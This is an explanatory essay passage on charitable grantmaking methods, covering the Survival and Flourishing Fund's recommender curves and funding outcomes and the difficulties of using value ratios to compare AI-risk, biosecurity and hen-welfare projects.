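Suppose a recommender with $350,000 values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6. The values fall in a straight line and reach zero at $500,000 for X and $300,000 for Y:

| Money X has already received | New money for X | New money for Y | Value of the last dollar to each |
|---|---|---|---|
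| None | $275,000 | $75,000 | 4.5 |
| $300,000 from another recommender | $125,000 | $225,000 | 1.5 |

Multiplying all of this recommender's values by a million would not change the grants, which depend only on the ratio of 10 to 6 and the shapes of the curves. Two recommenders can therefore take part without agreeing on how much the future is worth, or even on what they are measuring.

Someone still has to decide how much each recommender's judgement counts. Tallinn does this by drawing similar curves for the recommenders, and he can adjust the final grants. His choices greatly affect how much money each track directs. In 2025 the fund expected the three recommenders on the "freedom" track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million, almost as much as the six on the main track. The three on the "fairness" track directed $1.8 million.

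The method favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) acknowledges. In 2025, for example, the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and 97% of it came from the freedom track. The other recommenders may still have thought the institute worth funding, since a recommender has less reason to fund a group that somebody else is already supporting. But if every recommender makes large errors, choosing each one's favourites will also tend to select their largest overestimates. The fund partly offsets this with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves and directed about a tenth of the money in 2025.

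Curves contain more information than a ranking or a list of grants. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reused them to work out where more money would have gone. According to *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the biosecurity group SecureBio would get $780,000 of an extra $5 million, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000. With an extra $15 million, SecureBio's amount would rise only to $950,000, while METR's would rise to $1.21 million.

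The curves are only useful if they match what the recommenders believe. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed some of them when the post's author objected. The amount an applicant requests can also anchor the curves. If recommenders draw a straight line and assume that money stops being useful at the amount requested, a dollar at the $500,000 mark is worth half as much as the first dollar for a group that asks for $1 million, but nothing for a group that asks for $500,000. Asking for more therefore makes a group look better at every level of funding.

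Other donors may soon use similar methods. Lightcone Commons, a platform that grew partly out of work on the fund's process, lets funders share evaluators and split the cost of projects they all want to support. It had decided its first round of grants by November 2026.

### Ratios between different causes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants go mostly to AI projects, so its recommenders seldom have to compare an AI laboratory with a hen welfare campaign. In 2026 the fund added animal welfare and climate change, but planned separate rounds for them. The main round was to receive $14 million to $28 million, out of a total of $20 million to $40 million or more. The fund therefore settled much of the division between causes before its recommenders valued any projects.

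A ratio between causes has no unit, but it still depends on moral weights and the value of the future. Take a risk project that costs $100 million per basis point and a cage-free campaign. With Laura Duffy's figures for hens, the same two projects give very different ratios:

| What counts as the benefit of reducing risk | High welfare ranges for hens | Low welfare ranges for hens |
|---|---|---|
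| People alive in roughly the next 150 years | 1 | 16 |
| All generations, if risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one | 7,000 | 110,000 |

Someone who says the risk project is "about 100 times as good" has taken a position on both questions, perhaps without noticing. Asking for a ratio makes it easier to give an answer, but others will find it harder to see the reasoning behind it. By contrast, if one cage-free campaign frees twice as many hens per dollar as another, the ratio is 2 in every cell.

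Ratios are harder to use when some projects may be harmful. Some estimates in Sempere's second experiment were negative, and the geometric mean doesn't work with a mix of positive and negative numbers. A ratio also doesn't show direction, so two people can agree that one project has three times the effect of another but disagree about whether both do good or both do harm. Gooen suggests storing a pair of values instead of a single ratio for such cases.

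The choice of reference also matters, and a project that might do as much harm as good is a poor one. If Longview's AI fund were the reference in Rethink Priorities' model, raising the fund's chance of backfire by two percentage points would change Sentinel Bio's value from about 10 to about −10, even though nothing about Sentinel Bio had changed.

Donors can limit these problems by using ratios within each cause and stating explicitly how they convert between causes. Rethink Priorities puts all its funds on a common scale under each worldview. A relative value function could do something similar by storing a separate conversion between hens and humans for each worldview. The estimates for individual hen campaigns would then be the same under every worldview, so donors who disagreed about how much hens matter could still share research on which campaign helps hens most.
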